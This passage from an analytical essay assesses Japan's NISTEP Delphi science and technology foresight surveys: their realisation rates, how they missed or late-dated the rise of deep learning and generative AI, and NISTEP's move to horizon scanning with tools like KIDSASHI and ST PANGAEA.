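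A Delphi topic about AI could not show that the same technology might lead to either result. But the transformation scenarios describe a desirable society much better than they explain how to pay for it. One idea is a basic income funded by the intellectual property of the dead, but the published summary doesn't estimate how much that would raise. Citizens also had less control than the word "co-creation" suggests. They supplied the first visions and commented on the drafts, but practitioners wrote the scenarios.

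### Did the visions change the topics or the Basic Plan?

This time NISTEP collected the visions before the Delphi questionnaire of 2024, in the 2022 fiscal year, and published them in 2023, so they could have influenced the topics. The questionnaire also gained a field for cross-cutting social issues alongside its seven technical fields. The topics that Okamura, Ogura and Kurogi connect with the scenarios include a standard measure of prosperity that doesn't rely only on GDP, expected in 2035, and an international agreement on the well-being of several species, expected in 2043. These topics resemble what the citizens wanted, but the three researchers don't trace any topic to a vision, and the survey had included social topics since 2001.

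There is no known evidence that the visions changed the seventh Basic Plan, which began in 2026. NISTEP held the scenario workshops jointly with the Cabinet Office, which gave the ideas a possible route into policy. But any similar ideas about well-being in the plan could have come from elsewhere, because policymakers were already using them. In November 2025, Okamura, Ogura and Kurogi were still recommending that the government create a formal way to bring young people's views into policy.

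## Sudden change: deep learning and the turn to horizon scanning

NISTEP's main evidence for the reliability of its survey is the realisation rate, the share of an old survey's topics that later came about fully or partly. Cuhls gives rates of 69%, 68%, 73% and 66% for the first four surveys. In *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか*, NISTEP's Yokoo (2010) puts the rate for the first five at about 70%. She considers this reasonably reliable, since the lists included deliberately ambitious topics and rival technologies that could not all succeed. But a survey can have a high realisation rate and still miss the technologies that bring the most change.

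### What the realisation rate measures

NISTEP began these checks with the fifth survey and looks back at each survey once it is about 20 years old. For the 2009 check, the twelve expert panels set up for the ninth survey discussed the old topics and agreed to grade each as realised, partly realised or not realised. "Partly realised" was a generous grade, covering topics that had come about only in part and topics that had come about on one reading of their wording.

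The panels disregarded lateness, Yokoo explains, because it is often hard to establish the year in which something came about. Her example is a way to stop cancer from spreading. Every survey that included this topic put it 15 to 20 years ahead, so the expected date kept moving later. Respondents to the ninth survey expected a drug by 2023 and its use in society by 2032. If someone develops such a drug in 2040, all the earlier forecasts will count as realised.

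The realisation rate also counts topics that came early as successes. In the fifth survey (1992), respondents expected 46 life-science topics to come about in 2010 or later, but the panels judged that 29 of them already had, at least partly, by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two topics came early. Yokoo warns against taking comfort from a forecast that something is far off, and adds that Delphi surveys are generally poor at predicting breakthroughs.

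The rate also doesn't reflect technologies missing from the survey, because it divides the number of topics that came about by the number on the list. Yokoo acknowledges that the surveys left out some important technologies. To find out how many, NISTEP would have to start from the technologies that proved important and check whether an earlier survey had listed them. The existing data give only a slight indication of the problem. In communications, the panels attributed about 30% of the unrealised topics from the fourth and fifth surveys to the appearance of an alternative technology. In those cases the experts had identified the need, but a different technology met it.

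Washida and Yahata (2020) raise a different objection in *Predictive value of horizon scanning for future scenarios*, which is that a technology counts as realised once it is on the market, however few people use it. Their example comes from another government forecast, a 1991 Economic Planning Agency report, which estimated that the Japanese market for personal communications could reach about $2 billion in 2000 and $5 billion in 2010. The market for personal mobile phones was already $10 billion in 1999 and had passed $20 billion by 2005. The objection is slightly too strong for the Delphi survey, because some of its topics are worded to require widespread use.

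NISTEP later commissioned a more careful check of the fifth to seventh surveys, described in *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (Institute for Future Engineering, 2022). The institute's staff looked for press releases and news reports showing whether 1,596 topics had been realised. They referred the topics they could not settle to NISTEP's expert network, and people with forecasting experience made the final judgments. The realisation rate was again about 70%. The list included 147 topics from the fifth survey that the 2009 panels had marked as unrealised, which probably lowered the rate. However, the institute was checking surveys it had administered under its earlier name.

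Cuhls calls it "nonsense" to evaluate foresight as prediction, because its purpose is to get people to discuss technologies and then pursue or stop them. If officials read a forecast and drop the technology for good reasons, this scoring counts the topic as a failure even though the survey was useful. The objection is fair, but it weakens NISTEP's defence as much as its critics' case, because it means that realised topics don't prove the survey succeeded either. It also doesn't excuse leaving a technology off the list, since the survey can't prompt anyone to discuss a technology it omits.

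Even when a breakthrough is on the list, the forecast can give little warning. Yokoo's example is cloning from body cells, which respondents to the first survey expected by 2000. Respondents to the sixth survey answered just before scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, and they forecast 2015. Their topic was practical use in livestock, so Dolly's birth did not make the forecast wrong by 18 years, but the forecast gave no sign that scientists had overcome the main scientific obstacle. Yokoo's explanation is that the median hid far-sighted minority opinions, as in the superconductor case.

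### AI topics before and after 2012

Deep learning trains networks of many layers of simple artificial neurons on large amounts of data, so that programmers don't have to write the rules themselves. According to *人工知能（意味理解）分野の技術戦略策定に向けて* (2020), by the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a government agency that funds industrial research, attention to deep learning surged in 2012, after Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto presented deep networks that outperformed earlier methods at recognition.

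In *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移* (2025), NISTEP researchers Kishimoto and Tomizawa searched the roughly 10,000 topics of all twelve surveys for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and found 122 matching topics.

| Survey | Topics naming AI |
|---|---|
| First to third (1971–1982) | 0 |
| Fourth (1987) | 13 |
| Fifth (1992) | 14 |
| Sixth (1997) | 10 |
| Seventh (2001) | 5 |
| Eighth (2005) | 1 |
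| Ninth (2010) | 0 |
| Tenth (2015) | 6 |
| Eleventh (2019) | 29 |
| Twelfth (2022–2024) | 44 |

Kishimoto and Tomizawa link the two peaks to two AI booms that began around 1980 and 2010. The first centred on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Topics from 1987, such as an AI with the knowledge of a veteran teacher, fit that approach. AI almost disappeared from the lists when the boom ended, and the survey published two years before the 2012 breakthrough did not include it by name. This suggests that the committees listed AI when it was in fashion and were slow to see its return.

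The ninth survey may, however, have contained AI topics that the search missed, because a topic can describe AI without naming it. Even in the eleventh survey, the search missed several such topics, including one on the theory of deep learning.

For the same reason, the count cannot show whether any survey before 2012 named learning by neural networks as a route to AI. Some topics came close. The fourth and fifth surveys listed an AI that imitates the brain's process of thought. Another topic in the fifth, according to NISTEP's English summary, was the "elucidation of human memory, recognition and learning mechanisms", with models of them for use in computers. Learning did prove important, but the topic called for models based on an explanation of how people learn, and deep learning succeeded without one. A panel could reasonably mark this topic as unrealised even though machines that learn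 have transformed computing.

The claim that the survey missed deep learning is an inference from its record. None of the critics discussed so far states this claim, though Yokoo makes the general point about breakthroughs.

### Late forecasts after the breakthrough

By the eleventh survey in 2019, deep learning was well known in the field, and the problem had shifted from missing topics to forecast dates that were too late. NISTEP published these median dates for technical and social realisation.

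| Topic | Technical | Social | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue technology that people find natural | 2028 | 2030 | ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 |
| Convincing text, images or sound made to order | 2027 | 2029 | Text and image generators were in public use by the end of 2022 |
| Real-time translation of film dialogue | 2027 | 2029 | Consumer products translated live speech by 2025 |
| Automatic writing, debugging and testing of programs | 2029 | 2032 | By late 2026, AI agents often complete programming tasks that take a person a day |

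The dialogue forecast had the largest error. In 2019, 242 respondents forecast that natural conversation with a machine was nine years away, but it took less than four. Kishimoto and Tomizawa say that conversation with ChatGPT is natural enough to feel like talking to a person, and that the service spread rapidly from the start of 2023. The five-year answer bands don't explain the error, because 2022 falls in the "2025 or earlier" band and 2028 in the next one.

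The translation forecast was closer. ENEOS's *AI時代の自動翻訳技術* (2018) reports that machine translation between Japanese and English was so poor for decades that people mocked it, and then improved dramatically after 2010. The respondents of 2019 had already seen that improvement, which may have made them readier to expect more progress. The match is loose, though, since translating a film is harder than translating a conversation.

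Respondents also underestimated how much generated text and images would matter. They gave the topic an importance of 0.74 on the scale from −2 to +2, slightly below the average for information technology. Only 26% thought its use in society would require work on ethical, legal and social issues, and the same share thought it would require changes to the law. Five years later, AI to stop the spread of false information was among the twelfth survey's most important AI topics, with a score of 85 on the index that Kishimoto and Tomizawa use.

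Several of the twelfth survey's other AI topics soon became dated. In 2024, respondents rated the importance of an AI that can form hypotheses and test or prove them at 72. By late 2026, AI systems had proved some well-known mathematical conjectures and disproved others, although laboratory experiments still depended heavily on people. Another topic was a personal AI that serves as a family doctor, tutor, trainer or secretary (76). Companies now sell personal agents that browse the web, send emails and make purchases, which covers much of a secretary's work but not a doctor's. It is harder to judge whether a general-purpose AI better than human experts (79) exists yet, because the best systems beat most specialists on many tests but still fall short on some ordinary research work.

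Kishimoto and Tomizawa give importance scores for these topics but no dates, so the comparison cannot show how far off the forecasts were. Even so, at least two of the three had partly come about within two years, although the survey looks ahead to 2055. A survey that takes three years and appears every five is too slow for this field, even if its respondents judge well.

### What NISTEP scans

NISTEP first included horizon scanning in the eleventh survey. *The 11th S&T Foresight* (2020) gives growing uncertainty about the future as the reason and doesn't mention a failure to foresee advances in AI. The report separates outlooks, which experts broadly share, from signs, which only some people have noticed, a distinction that a median of survey responses can't show.

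One of its tools is KIDSASHI, which Urashima (2023) of NISTEP describes in *Future of S&T developments contributing to Carbon neutrality*. Every day the software collects research news from the websites of about 300 organisations, mainly major universities and companies. NISTEP analyses the news, partly with AI, for trends and weak signals. For the eleventh survey, NISTEP staff and workshop participants also wrote 140 "KIDSASHI stories", short descriptions of a possible change with its likely effects, concerns and sources. One describes a society in which health records and early treatment keep people healthy all their lives.

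The committees that wrote the Delphi topics received material from a separate search. NISTEP's staff chose keywords for each field. Software then turned each document into a list of numbers representing the meanings of its nouns, and ranked the documents by how closely their numbers matched those of the keywords. The material for each field included the ten closest topics from the tenth survey, ten press releases and 100 publicly funded research projects.

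This method works well for finding more material on subjects the staff already have in mind, but an unfamiliar idea may rank low because it shares few words with the keywords. A committee that starts from the previous survey's topics is also likely to repeat them. NISTEP reports that the committees made limited use of the material because there was too much of it and it did not show change over time. Participants in the workshop on future society had too little time to discuss their material.

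For the twelfth survey, NISTEP relied more on people. Kurogi describes three questionnaires between 2020 and 2023, in which members of NISTEP's expert network gave more than 2,300 answers naming technologies they were watching. From the second questionnaire on, NISTEP asked separately for "sign" technologies, whose feasibility is still unknown but which would greatly change research, the economy or society if they worked. This separate question is NISTEP's best answer to the problem of breakthroughs, because one expert can record an unlikely idea without having it averaged with the majority's views.

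NISTEP displays the experts' answers on top of a map of research projects called ST PANGAEA. The map covers 73,276 projects that the government's main grant programme funded between 2020 and 2022. Software averaged the meanings of the words in each project's description, then placed similar projects close together. Many of the answers concern the life sciences, engineering and especially information science, and experts from many other fields also named AI. Kurogi suggests looking for places on the map where experts from several disciplines are interested in the same thing, since new technologies often come from collaboration between fields.

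By 2020 AI was no longer an early sign, so its prominence on the map is weak evidence that the method can find the next surprise. The map is also made from funded Japanese research, so an idea that nobody in Japan is funded to study has no area of its own and will appear beside existing work that uses similar words.

### Could scanning find an outsider's idea?

Deep learning is an awkward test because its pioneers were outsiders only in a limited sense. Hinton worked at a major university, but it was in Canada, and his approach had long been unpopular. Urashima doesn't list KIDSASHI's 300 organisations. If they are mostly Japanese, the tool would probably have missed Hinton's early work. If they include leading foreign universities, it might have collected the news, but someone at NISTEP would still have had to pick it out from thousands of other announcements. Press offices also tend to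 publicise results once they look successful, so their announcements come late for anyone looking for early signs.

The questionnaires have a similar limit, because work by someone outside the network, such as a hobbyist or the founder of a small company, can appear in the results only if a member has noticed it. An established expert may well know about an unpopular idea in a neighbouring field, though, and NISTEP lets respondents name technologies they don't work on.

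Washida and Yahata offer the most direct evidence that scanning might forecast better than older methods. In May 2019 they sent an online questionnaire to 1,135 people in Japan aged 20 to 69 and received 262 valid replies. Respondents read 20 scenarios written between 2006 and 2014 and said how far each had become reality and whether Japanese society had changed significantly in that respect. The table gives the average share of respondents who agreed fully or somewhat.

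| Source of scenarios | Method | Number | Accurate | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan Science and Technology Agency, 2006 | Scanning | 8 | 40.3% | 49.0% |
| Hitotsubashi University students, 2012 | Scanning | 6 | 42.7% | 43.9% |
| NEDO, 2007 | Technology roadmap | 3 | 24.0% | 38.4% |
| Deloitte, 2014 | Conventional forecasting | 3 | 30.8% | 41.0% |

The differences were statistically significant, but the comparison was uneven. NEDO's scenarios described Japan around 2025, so respondents judged them six years early. One had skyscrapers over 1,000 metres tall covering the sky of Japan's large cities, and another had police robots on street corners. The scanning scenarios from 2006 were set in 2019, the year of the questionnaire, and many described broad trends, such as growing inequality or more sophisticated crime, that people can easily agree have happened. Washida and Yahata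 also measured public opinion, not whether the events took place. Four of the 14 scanning scenarios scored below NEDO's average.

None of the 20 scenarios came from NISTEP. Washida and Yahata considered using its Delphi forecasts but rejected them because they did not describe social change for the general public and looked too far ahead. The study therefore cannot show that scanning works better than a Delphi survey. Washida and Yahata also attribute the scanning scenarios' success partly to the researchers' instructions to think of themselves as ordinary members of society. NISTEP asks experts to answer as experts, so even a sound result might not apply to its surveys.

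Washida has a stake in the method, as he helped to develop the 2006 scenarios and has written books about foresight. In *ホライゾン・スキャニング手法による未来洞察活動* (2018), Washida, Shichijo and Awata promote scanning workshops as an alternative to Delphi surveys, arguing that specialists are especially prone to preconceptions. They also criticise Japan's national foresight for not moving beyond conventional technology forecasting and for having little connection with company strategy. Awata worked at the Japan Research Institute, which sells consulting based on scanning, and Yahata worked in the same laboratory. Shichijo had previously worked on forecasting at NISTEP.

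The 2020 study also presents as a success a 2014 forecast by either Washida or Yahata, without naming which. The forecaster collected reports on infected mosquitoes, syphilis and tuberculosis, and concluded that a pandemic was a serious danger. Washida and Yahata say that this "surprisingly foresaw clearly" what happened with COVID-19. But this example, like the superconductor hints, was picked with hindsight. None of the reports concerned a new respiratory virus, and they came from a database that gains many unusual signals every day.
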